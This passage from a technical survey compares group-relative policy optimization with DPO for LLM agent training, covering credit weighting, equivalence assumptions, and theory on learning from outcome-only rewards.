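| Step-level DPO, $\beta=1$, no reference policy | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Within-tree GRPO, undivided | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Within-tree GRPO, divided | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

DPO learns most from nodes where the policy usually loses. Both versions of GRPO learn most from evenly split nodes, but the division flattens the profile. A node with $p = 0.1$ gets 36% as much weight as an even one without the division and 60% with it. (In small groups the division has less effect. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight rollouts and a 5% success rate, the update reaches only 54% of its large-group size.)

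$D$ is the gradient of the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the weight measures how strongly a method increases the log-odds. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds at a node and the learning rate is 1. If $p$ starts at 0.1, one expected update raises it to 0.21 with DPO, 0.13 with divided GRPO and 0.11 with undivided GRPO. If $p$ starts at 0.9, all three methods raise it to between 0.91 and 0.92.

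The comparison changes when it is based on how much weight each method gives to a gain in $p$ itself. Undivided GRPO gives a one-percentage-point gain the same weight at every node. It emphasizes even nodes ($p = 0.5$) most only because $p$ changes most easily there. DPO gives a one-point gain nine times as much weight at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 0.9$. Divided GRPO gives a one-point gain equal weight at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, about 1.7 times its weight at an even node.

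DPO's large weight on hard nodes also assumes that somebody has already found a winning continuation. GRPO's extra factor of $p$ is the probability of sampling one. If the DPO trainer has to sample its pairs too, drawing two continuations per node and keeping only pairs with one win and one loss, a usable pair turns up with probability $2p(1-p)$. The expected weight is then

$$2p(1-p)\cdot(1-p) = 2p(1-p)^2$$

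At $p = 0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9, this comes to 0.162, 0.25 and 0.018. Hard nodes still get far more weight than easy ones, but less than nodes with even odds. The objective also changes from $\log p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$, the probability that at least one of two continuations wins.

### The weight as a choice

For a single node, the weight changes only the speed of learning, but across nodes that share parameters it also determines how much each node counts relative to the others. A trainer can choose the weight directly with a method from Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who pick an increasing function $f$, estimate $p$ by the group's success rate $\hat p$, and multiply the undivided credits by $f'(\hat p)$. With $f(p) = \log p$, the trainer divides the credits by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. This change gives GRPO the objective that DPO has under the proposition's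 assumption, without building any pairs.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces this method as MaxRL. The logarithm can be written as a series,

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. With $N$ rollouts per prompt, the practical version of MaxRL follows the gradient of the first $N-1$ terms, so it values a gain in $p$ at

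$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{N-1}}{p}$$

With eight rollouts and a 5% success rate, this is about 6, whereas the full logarithm gives 20. Small groups can't reproduce the logarithm's emphasis on hard prompts because, at that success rate, most groups of eight contain no success.

In that paper's experiments, MaxRL outperformed both GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE on every model and task tested. On mathematics problems, it needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than GRPO to reach the same result. These comparisons involved whole responses rather than turns, but they suggest that the weight, treated as a detail in the proposition, can matter a good deal.

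It is less clear that the logarithm is the right choice. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function over $p$ itself, and expect the best one to vary with the task. They also point out that a sufficiently expressive model would reach the same optimum with any increasing function of $p$, since all of them are largest at $p = 1$. *RL2ML* (2026) describes a continuous family of objectives that runs from $p$ to $\log p$ and beyond, and cautions that moving closer to the logarithm isn't necessarily better when rollouts are limited. An agent's success rate at a node may be very low because an earlier mistake has almost decided the outcome. Giving such nodes extra weight teaches the agent to recover, which is useful only if it will keep reaching them.

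### Groups of two whole responses

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue separately for the link with DPO in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. They consider complete responses to a prompt and don't assume that only two are possible. They call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of better samples and lowers that of worse ones, with coefficients that may differ for each token. GRPO with binary rewards meets this definition because its update contrasts successes with failures, and DPO meets it with one better and one worse sample.

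This proves that GRPO and DPO belong to the same family, but the family is large because its definition leaves the coefficients open. Li and colleagues also rewrote GRPO as a contrast, and they show that a group's update is a sum over every pair of one success and one failure, with the same coefficient for each pair. DPO gives each pair its own coefficient, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses.

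If what matters is the contrast between success and failure, a group of two should be enough. When exactly one of two rollouts succeeds, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 1/2, so the success gets a credit of +1 and the failure gets −1. Otherwise, both get zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) found in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that for groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation reduces the credit to the sign of the difference in reward. Even with graded rewards, the credit therefore depends only on which response was better, not on how much better it was.

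Credits of ±1 average out to the correct values. A successful rollout gets +1 only if its partner fails, which happens with probability $1-p$, and a failed rollout gets −1 only if its partner succeeds, which happens with probability $p$. The average credit is therefore $1-p$ for a success and $-p$ for a failure, the same as in GRPO with an exact baseline and without division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on the objective here, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation.

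Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of sixteen on mathematics problems. They trained for ten passes over about 7,500 questions, using either the MATH dataset or a subset of DAPO-Math, and tested on five benchmarks with 32 attempts per question. Averaging their accuracies over the five benchmarks gives:

| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training hours (2 / 16) |
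|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

The paper's main result is that groups of two keep 98.1% of the larger groups' performance with an eighth of the rollouts and about a fifth of the training time. They keep about 94% of the accuracy gain over the untrained model, and 85% for the DeepSeek model, which is still very good for so few rollouts. Tests on geometry and code gave broadly similar learning curves for the two group sizes.

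The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of group size, though. Wu and colleagues kept each batch at 512 rollouts by using 256 prompts with groups of two and 32 prompts with groups of sixteen. The run with groups of two therefore had about 290 updates, compared with about 2,340 for groups of sixteen, and its learning rate was eight times as high. A run with groups of sixteen, fewer updates and a higher learning rate might have saved much of the same time. The objectives also differ, since groups of two maximise $p$ and groups of sixteen maximise approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. With groups of two, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 19% as much weight as one it solves half the time. With groups of sixteen, it gets about 32% as much.

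Small groups also waste more rollouts on hard prompts. At a 5% success rate, both rollouts get the same reward in about 90% of pairs, so those pairs contribute no gradient. Wu and colleagues respond that eight pairs are as likely to include a success as one group of sixteen. This is true when the number of rollouts is equal, but in their main experiment each question got only an eighth as many rollouts with pairs as with groups of sixteen. When they replaced the pairs that gave no gradient with new samples in a longer run on MATH, groups of two overtook groups of sixteen in less time.

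Results elsewhere have been much worse. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of four, and 69% of the groups were silent. Group-relative credits led to an accuracy of 28.4%, averaged over seven seeds. Giving every success +1 and every failure −1, even in unanimous groups, led to 73.8%. Both kinds of credit push the success rate upward on average, so methods with nearly the same expected direction can still reach very different accuracies. However, 28.4% is surprisingly low for such easy problems, and the training may have broken down for reasons beyond silent groups.

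In all of these experiments, each episode was a single response to a prompt. The results support using small groups to save compute, but they don't show whether a pair of outcomes is enough to assign credit to one turn of a long task.

### When the updates are identical

There is one case in which the two methods make exactly the same update, whatever the number of possible continuations. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the log-probability gradients of the success and the failure in a mixed pair. The first update of divided GRPO is

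$$\tfrac12\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

DPO's update is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_+ - s_-)$. If the reference policy is a copy of the current model, the margin $m$ is zero and the weight is $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 1$, the two updates are equal, provided neither method divides by the length of the text. Any other $\beta$ only rescales the learning rate.

The same reasoning applies to a single turn if both messages start from the same restored state. For example, when exactly one of RTPO's two continuations at a fork succeeds, the RTPO update points in the same direction as the first step-level DPO update on those two messages.

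DPO and GRPO match for only one update. If the trainer reuses the pair, DPO's weight falls as the margin grows, while GRPO's probability ratios raise the weight on the successful message's tokens until clipping sets their gradient to zero. To keep DPO close to GRPO, a trainer would need to collect new pairs and refresh the reference policy after every update.

If GRPO and DPO both penalise drift from a fixed reference policy, they generally converge to different policies. DPO's target is the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's final policy has a different form, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and partly because its penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Changing both would restore the exponential form.

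## Checking the assumptions behind an equivalence claim

A proof that two credit methods are equivalent may mean that a trainer can swap one for the other, or only that their formulas look alike. A reader can find out which by identifying what the two methods share, then relaxing the proof's assumptions one at a time and comparing the theorem with the algorithm that produced the experimental results. The two-continuation proposition for Tree-GRPO is a good case to practise on because the arithmetic is short.

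### What the methods share

Most of these methods move the policy along a weighted sum over the texts $y_i$ that it might write from a given point:

$$\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The coefficient $c_i$ combines how often $y_i$ appears in the training data with the credit it gets there. Adding the same multiple of $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ to every coefficient has no effect, for the same reason that a baseline has none on average. So shift each method's coefficients until they sum to zero, and then compare them:

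| Coefficients of the two methods | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, with one constant for all prompts | The expected gradient, up to the learning rate | Undivided GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline |
| Proportional, with a constant that varies between prompts | The direction on each prompt | GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation |
| Equal only in sign | The form | GRPO and DPO in general |

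Two methods can take different paths during training and still share an optimum. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where both losses give comparable classifiers if there is enough data. But a training run that stops after a few hundred updates may end far from the optimum, so knowing that two methods share an optimum doesn't help much in predicting which will do better in practice.

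A claim can be worded more strongly than its proof supports. Wu and colleagues write that "GRPO and DPO optimize the same underlying objective", but they prove only that the two share a form. They also note that GRPO generates its own data, uses importance ratios, and contrasts varying numbers of successes and failures, while DPO usually learns from fixed pairs.

The Tree-GRPO proposition does better than this under its own assumption of only two continuations. In that case, the two methods have the same direction at each node but weight the node differently.

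### Adding a third continuation

Suppose that three continuations are possible from a node. Two of them win, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the third loses, with probability 0.5. The success rate is 0.5, so undivided GRPO with an exact baseline gives each winner a credit of +0.5 and the loser −0.5. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the coefficients

$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05, \qquad 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$$

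or, in proportion, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.

For DPO, keep the proposition's temperature of 1 and its missing reference policy, and sample the pairs from the policy. The weight on a pair is then the loser's probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of drawing the pair, and leaving out a factor of 2 for the order of the draws, gives

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.4 + 0.5} = \frac{8}{72}, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.5} = \frac{3}{72}$$

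The loser is in both pairs, so its coefficient is $-11/72$. Scaled to make the loser's coefficient −1, DPO's coefficients are 8/11, 3/11 and −1. Both sets sum to zero but are not proportional, so the directions now differ and only the form is still the same.

If each continuation has its own logit, the GRPO and DPO directions are only about four degrees apart here. But the rare winner's share of the upward push can differ greatly between the two methods when the winners' probabilities are very unequal. With winners at probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 and a loser at 0.1, the rare winner gets 1.1% of the push under GRPO and 9.2% under DPO. DPO therefore does more to preserve variety among successful continuations.

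The cause is the weight on each pair. Undivided GRPO counts every pair of a winner and a loser equally, and Zhou and colleagues prove that when rewards are graded, it weights each pair only by the difference in reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) similarly observes that in the divided version, a rollout's weight depends only on how many rollouts in the group were right and wrong. The model's confidence in the text doesn't affect the weight in either version of GRPO, but it determines the weight in the proposition's version of DPO.

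This makes the proposition's DPO almost unusable for real rollouts. Suppose the average log-probability of a token is −0.3, and compare a success of 1,000 tokens with a failure of 1,100. The failure's log-probability is about 30 lower, so the weight on the pair is about $e^{-30}$, practically zero. If the success were 100 tokens longer instead, the weight would be practically 1. DPO would mostly learn from pairs in which the success is longer, regardless of the success rate at the node.

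### Restoring the reference policy and the temperature

DPO normally avoids this problem by measuring each log-probability against a reference policy. To see what that does to the proposition, return to two continuations. Let $p$ be the current probability of the winner and $p_0$ its probability under the reference policy. With temperature $\beta$, the margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

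and the weight on the contrast between winner and loser is

$$w = \beta\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{\beta}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Training usually starts with the reference policy equal to the current one. The fraction in the denominator is then 1, so the weight is $\beta/2$ whatever $p$ is. The weight equals the proposition's $1-p$ only if $\beta = 1$ and $p_0 = 1/2$, so leaving out the reference policy amounts to assuming one that assigns equal probability to both continuations.

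The extra emphasis on hard nodes therefore depends on having no reference policy, but practical DPO uses one. With a reference policy, the weight reflects how far the policy has moved at a node since training began rather than how hard the node is. If the winner's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at $\beta = 1$, but only from 0.050 to 0.045 at $\beta = 0.1$.

A constant weight on the contrast corresponds to maximising the log-odds of success. GRPO would have roughly this objective too if it divided by the variance of the rewards instead of the standard deviation, as Davis and Recht point out. This comparison assumes that somebody supplies a pair at every node. If the trainer has to sample two continuations and discard the pairs with equal outcomes, DPO's expected weight at the start is

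$$2p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\beta}{2} = \beta\,p(1-p)$$

This is undivided GRPO's weight times a constant. The same proportionality holds for any number of continuations, because every pair starts with the same weight of $\beta/2$. In the three-continuation example, both methods now push in the proportions 0.8, 0.2 and −1. Restoring the reference policy therefore makes the expected gradients match across all nodes at the first update, which is more than the proposition claims. They stop matching as the pairs' margins grow at different rates.

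### Comparing where training ends

Suppose that the winner starts at $p_0 = 0.1$ and that rewards are 1 and 0. If the trainer maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

Training should end at $p = 0.23$ with $\beta = 1$ and at $p = 0.86$ with $\beta = 0.25$. DPO ends at the same values if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the better continuation wins every comparison, as it does when both outcomes are fixed, the labels are hard and push $p$ towards 1 for any $\beta$.

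Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) here means maximising a reward with a KL penalty. They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the policy that maximises this penalised reward makes the preferred response the more likely one. In the example, the condition holds at $\beta = 0.25$, where training ends at 0.86, but not at $\beta = 1$, where it ends at 0.23.

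The condition determines whether the penalised optimum ranks the better response first, not whether the methods agree. At $\beta = 1$, DPO with Bradley–Terry labels also ends at 0.23, so the two methods agree even though the worse response stays more likely. At $\beta = 0.25$ the condition holds, but DPO with hard labels goes to 1 instead of 0.86.

Their warning about weak gradients is more useful. If the preferred text starts with a log-probability 50 below the other's and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the gradient falls from 0.05 to about 0.0007 by the time the two are equally likely. A run can easily stop before that, with a low loss and the wrong text still more likely. Yang and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred responses ended up with almost no probability. With only two possible continuations,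 both can't lose probability, because whatever one loses the other gains.

The endpoint formula also assumes that the reference policy is fixed. Ji and colleagues use a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, and their printed algorithm copies the current policy into the reference at every training step. The penalty then slows each step but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point, so the formula doesn't apply.

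### Checking where the data comes from

DPO can train on pairs that someone collected months earlier, whereas the derivation of GRPO's expected gradient assumes rollouts from the current policy. Yao and colleagues found a link between the methods that doesn't depend on this assumption. They start from the same KL-penalised objective as DPO, with coefficient $\tau$ and the current policy as reference, and ask each pair of responses to satisfy

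$$R_i - R_j = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}\right]$$

The first gradient step on the squared error of this equation, summed over all pairs, is the undivided GRPO update up to a constant. DPO fits the same difference of log-ratios with a logistic loss. The derivation extends to multi-turn trajectories, but it covers only the first step and doesn't guarantee that repeated steps on old data will improve the policy.

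Their own counterexample shows how this can fail. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of a fixed dataset. The mean reward is 0.58, so the coefficients are

$$0.3 \times (-0.58) = -0.174, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$$

The second action gets the largest push because it is common. If the trainer keeps reusing this dataset without correcting for its age, the push never changes and the policy converges to the second action. With fresh samples, the policy would converge to the third, because the second action's credit turns negative once the policy's mean reward passes 0.8.

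DPO on pairs from the same dataset would eventually find the best action, because the third action wins every comparison with the second, and that pair keeps its weight until the model has learned to separate them. This result requires every possible action to appear in the data. A language model trained on fixed pairs can move probability to texts that appear in none of them.

GRPO uses importance ratios and clipping to handle data sampled from an older policy, but the proposition includes neither. An exact correction needs the ratio for the whole rollout, which is very unstable. If every token became 1% more likely, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Trainers therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which makes the gradient biased once the policy has moved.

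Clipping seems to matter more than the importance ratios. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, using rollouts from earlier policies. Removing the ratios made almost no difference when clipping was kept, but training without clipping collapsed. A much wider clipping range sped up learning in every setting except the one that used only data from the initial model. An equivalence proof that omits clipping may therefore leave out the part of the algorithm that keeps training stable.

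### Replacing the exact baseline with a small group

The proposition subtracts the true success rate $p$, but a trainer has only the mean of a few rollouts. With independent rollouts and a fixed group size, subtracting that mean instead only rescales the expected update, as long as the update isn't divided by the standard deviation. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that this division doesn't remove the bias they found in mixed groups. The bias is a reason to check that a comparison treats silent groups the same way for both methods, but not a reason to reject an equivalence, because silent groups balance it out in the undivided update. DPO's dataset contains only mixed pairs, while GRPO's expected update also averages over silent groups.

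The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on group size. Tree-GRPO's default trees have three rollouts, so with binary rewards every mixed tree has either one success or two, and the standard deviation is the same in both cases. For three independent rollouts, the division therefore only changes the learning rate, and the objective is still $p$. In a large group, the objective would become $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Rollouts in a tree aren't fully independent, but the standard deviation is still the same for every mixed tree.

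### Letting the environment reply at random

Ji and colleagues include the environment's probabilities in their general description of an agent, but in the proposition they write the probability of the winning continuation as a product of policy probabilities alone. This is correct only if the agent's messages determine the outcome.

After the good query in the search example, the success rate is 0.75, so the proposition would give DPO a weight of $1-p = 0.25$. But DPO computes its weight from the model's own probabilities. The model opens each page half the time, so a pair in which the right page succeeded and the wrong page failed gets a weight of 0.5. Correcting this requires knowing how often the search service fails.

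Randomness can also change the endpoint. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent writes the good query, and keep its choice of page at even odds. The good query wins 90% of the usable pairs. Without a reference policy and with $\beta = 1$, a pair that the good query wins pushes towards it with weight $1-r$, and a pair that it loses pushes away with weight $r$. The average push is

$$0.9\,(1-r) - 0.1\,r = 0.9 - r$$

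Training with the proposition's DPO stops when the agent writes the good query 90% of the time, which gives a success rate of 70%. GRPO continues to 100%, which gives a success rate of 75%. Some of the randomness in this example comes from the later choice of page, but an unpredictable reply has the same effect. This randomness matters more when two messages are closer in quality. If their success rates were 60% and 50%, the proposition's DPO would choose the better message only 60% of the time.

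A lower temperature reduces the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that writes both messages equally often, the last example would end at about 98%. Copying the current policy into the reference after every update removes the stopping point, because each pair then has a weight of $\beta/2$ and the better message wins more pairs than it loses.

Whether this assumption holds depends on the environment. Most of the Tree-GRPO experiments search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where the same query should return the same passages. The web experiments use a live search service, so the assumption is less likely to hold there.

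### Comparing the theorem with the algorithm

The last step is to list everything the algorithm does that the theorem leaves out. Zhou and colleagues make this easy by stating that their main analysis omits reward normalisation, importance ratios and the KL penalty, all of which they treat in a supplement. For Tree-GRPO, the reader has to find the omissions by comparing the proposition with the training objective and the table of settings.

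The proposition covers a single node, while Tree-GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a whole tree, whose rollouts may fork at different turns. This looks like a serious mismatch but turns out to be mostly harmless. Let $s_i$ be the direction that makes rollout $i$ more likely. For a tree of $n$ rollouts with mean reward $\bar R$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}(R_i - \bar R)\,s_i = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

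If two rollouts share their opening turns, those turns cancel in $s_i - s_j$, so the pooled update compares each pair of rollouts from the turn where they split. This argument supports reading within-tree credit as preference learning better than the proposition does, because it allows any number of continuations. However, the cancellation requires every token to have equal weight, and the length averaging in Tree-GRPO's objective violates that condition.

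The between-tree term adds comparisons between rollouts from different trees. These rollouts may share only the prompt, so each pair compares whole attempts instead of continuations from one node. With two trees of three rollouts each and no division, a pair within a tree has three times the weight of a pair from different trees. The proposition does not cover the between-tree term, although training on small trees collapsed without it.

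Dividing by the standard deviation can matter more than the name "normalisation" suggests, because the rewards aren't strictly 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues subtract 0.2 when an answer has the wrong format. If all three rollouts in a tree fail and one of them also breaks the format, their rewards are 0, 0 and −0.2. After division, the within-tree credits are

$$+0.71, \qquad +0.71, \qquad -1.41$$

A tree with one success and two properly formatted failures gives +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A formatting error therefore produces as strong a signal as solving the task. In the web experiments, the reward is an F1 score, which measures partial overlap with the correct answer, so small differences between wrong answers can grow in the same way.

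The settings also show how many updates use rollouts from an older policy. On the Wikipedia questions, Ji and colleagues split each batch of 512 into minibatches of 64, which gives eight updates per batch. Only the first update starts from the policy that generated the rollouts, so the other seven depend on ratios and clipping.

### A checklist for equivalence claims

The table applies to claims that link group-relative credit to preference training. "Undivided" means without division by the standard deviation.

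| Assumption | Usual status in agent training | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|
| Only two continuations are possible | False, since a model can word even a simple search in many ways | The methods divide the push differently among winners, and may share only a form |
| DPO has no reference policy and $\beta = 1$ | False for ordinary DPO | The weight starts at $\beta/2$ at every node and then depends on how far the node has moved |
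| Labels and penalties lead to the same endpoint | Often false, because outcomes give hard labels | DPO keeps widening the margin, while a KL penalty stops at a finite one |
| Rollouts come from the current policy | True for the first update on a new batch, false for later ones and for fixed pairs | Common actions can beat better ones, and clipping affects whether training is stable |
| The baseline equals the success rate | Roughly true in large groups, false at a fork with two or three continuations | The expected undivided update only changes length if rollouts are independent, but silent groups and the effect of division need checking |
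| Messages determine the outcome | Plausible for fixed document collections and well-isolated sandboxes, false for live websites and simulated users | DPO's weight no longer matches the success rate, and training can stop before it reaches the best action |
| Rewards are 0 or 1 | False if the trainer adds format penalties or partial scores | Division can make a small difference count as much as success |
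| Each node has its own group | False when a method pools a tree | Undivided credit still compares rollouts from their fork if all tokens count equally, but length averaging breaks this |
| Credit comes only from within the tree | False for the full Tree-GRPO method | Some of the update compares whole rollouts instead of continuations from the same history |

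## What an outcome can reveal about a single turn

A credit method can fail because of its data even if its formula is right. A turn's effect on the outcomes may be so faint that detecting it would take more trajectories than the trainer can collect. The data can also be ambiguous. If a helpful turn and a harmful one would have left exactly the same records, more sampling can't tell them apart.

### Coverage and the price of totals

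*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much a learner loses when each recorded trajectory has only a total reward instead of a reward for every step. The method fits a reward for each step so that their sum matches the recorded total, then passes the fitted rewards to any algorithm that requires step rewards.

The danger is that the fitted rewards add up correctly on the old trajectories but not on those of a new policy. How serious this is depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent what the new policy would do. Let $d_t^{\pi}(z,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $z$ at turn $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The state-action coefficient is the largest ratio between the new policy $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data:

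$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{t,z,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(z,a)}{d_t^{\text{data}}(z,a)}$$

The trajectory coefficient $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the same ratio for complete trajectories, and it can be much larger. For example, suppose a task has 60 turns and two options per turn, and the state is just the turn number. If the data policy chooses each option with equal probability and the new policy always chooses the first, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$.

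With $n$ trajectories of $T$ turns, Jia and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards misjudge the new policy's expected total by at most a constant times

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must contain the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as $T^3 C_{\text{sa}}$. Learning from step rewards also takes a number proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}$ in the worst case, so having only totals costs at most a polynomial factor in the number of turns. At 60 turns $T^3$ is 216,000, which makes the bound useless as a forecast, but it does rule out exponential growth when coverage is good.

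### Why errors can't hide in the total

The smaller coefficient is enough, which is surprising because the fitted reward could be too high in turn 3 and too low in turn 40. These errors would cancel in the old data, but a new policy might encounter only one of them.

The change-of-measure lemma in the paper excludes this. Let $f(z,a)$ be the error in the fitted reward for one turn and $f(\tau)$ the sum of the errors over a trajectory. Up to a logarithmic factor,

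$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim T^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that once the state is known, what happened before it has no bearing on what comes after. Given the state at turn $t$, the errors before and after it are therefore independent, and their variances add up. If the total error is always small, both parts must be nearly constant for any state that the data policy visits often. Let $c(z)$ be the error accumulated on the way to state $z$. Then a single turn from $z$ to $z'$ must have an error of about

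$$f(z,a) \approx c(z') - c(z)$$

The sum of these differences telescopes to nearly zero along any route, including routes that only the new policy takes. The argument can fail at states that are rare in the data, but the new policy visits those states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the policy that collected the data.

The same equation shows that the fitted rewards may reveal little about individual turns. Moving an amount $c(z)$ of reward from the turns after a state to the turns before it leaves every total unchanged. SPA-RL's estimated rewards can be shifted in the same way. The learner may therefore be unable to identify which turns mattered, even though the theorem guarantees that it can find a good policy.

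The result means less for agents whose tasks reward only the final outcome. In such tasks the true step rewards are zero until the last turn, so a dataset with step rewards contains nothing that the totals don't. Comparing the two is informative only when the outcome is a sum of parts that somebody could have recorded separately.

The other limitation is that an agent with its full history in context never returns to a state. Jia and colleagues note that when the text so far is the state, $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially becomes $C_{\text{traj}}$. If a new policy makes each of 60 messages at most 10% more likely, the coefficient is at most $1.1^{60}$, or about 300, but if it doubles the probability of each message, the coefficient is $2^{60}$ again. This is a reason to collect fresh rollouts often, or to describe states so that they can recur.

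### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also asked which quantities can safely replace step rewards if the trainer can run rollouts. They prove that the advantage function of any fixed policy $\mu$ works. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(z_t,a_t)\right]$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage is also the one with the highest expected reward.

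Action values don't have this property. Suppose an agent can open either an archive or a summary in its first turn. After the archive, one follow-up always succeeds, but $\mu$ chooses it only 10% of the time and otherwise fails. After the summary, every follow-up succeeds 60% of the time. If $\mu$ opens each source half of the time, its overall success rate is 0.35.

| Route | Success rate | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
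|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, then the right follow-up | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |
| Summary, then any follow-up | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

An agent trained to maximize the sum of action values opens the summary and succeeds 40 percentage points less often than it could. Action values reward it in every turn for being in a state from which the policy $\mu$ would do well. The sum of advantages along each route equals that route's success rate minus 0.35, so summed advantages rank the routes correctly.

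### When totals are much worse

The guarantee for recorded data doesn't apply to an agent that has to explore, but *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) proves a similar one for that case. The proof replaces coverage with *coverability*, the coverage of the best dataset anyone could collect for the task. If coverability is bounded, the paper's algorithm again needs a number of trajectories proportional to $T^3$.

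The algorithm has to choose the reward model and the value function together. If it fits the reward model first, it can get stuck on a worse action, as a small example in the paper shows. Action 1 has a true total reward of 0.40 and action 2 has 0.39. One candidate reward model predicts these totals, and another predicts 0.38 and 0.39. If the algorithm adopts the wrong model, it takes action 2, observes 0.39 as predicted, and never tries action 1.

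Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. The agent has to find a secret direction $v$ in a $d$-dimensional space. It picks a direction $a$ from a long list, and the expected rewards of the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\,0)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

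The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how close the guess is, so a learner that sees $r_2$ can use it to improve the next guess. The inner products cancel in the total, and with $b = 2/3$ the expected total is 7/9 for the right direction and 2/3 for every wrong one. A learner that sees only totals therefore has to try the directions more or less one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. With step rewards, a number of trajectories proportional to $d^2$ is enough.

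Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives an exponential cost from the length of the task instead. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, because both can lead to the same next state. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states are just after the step in question, and let $\eta < 1$ be the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. After $k$ more steps, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ is left in the outcome. A test that uses only outcomes therefore needs on the order of

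$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{k}\Delta^2}$$

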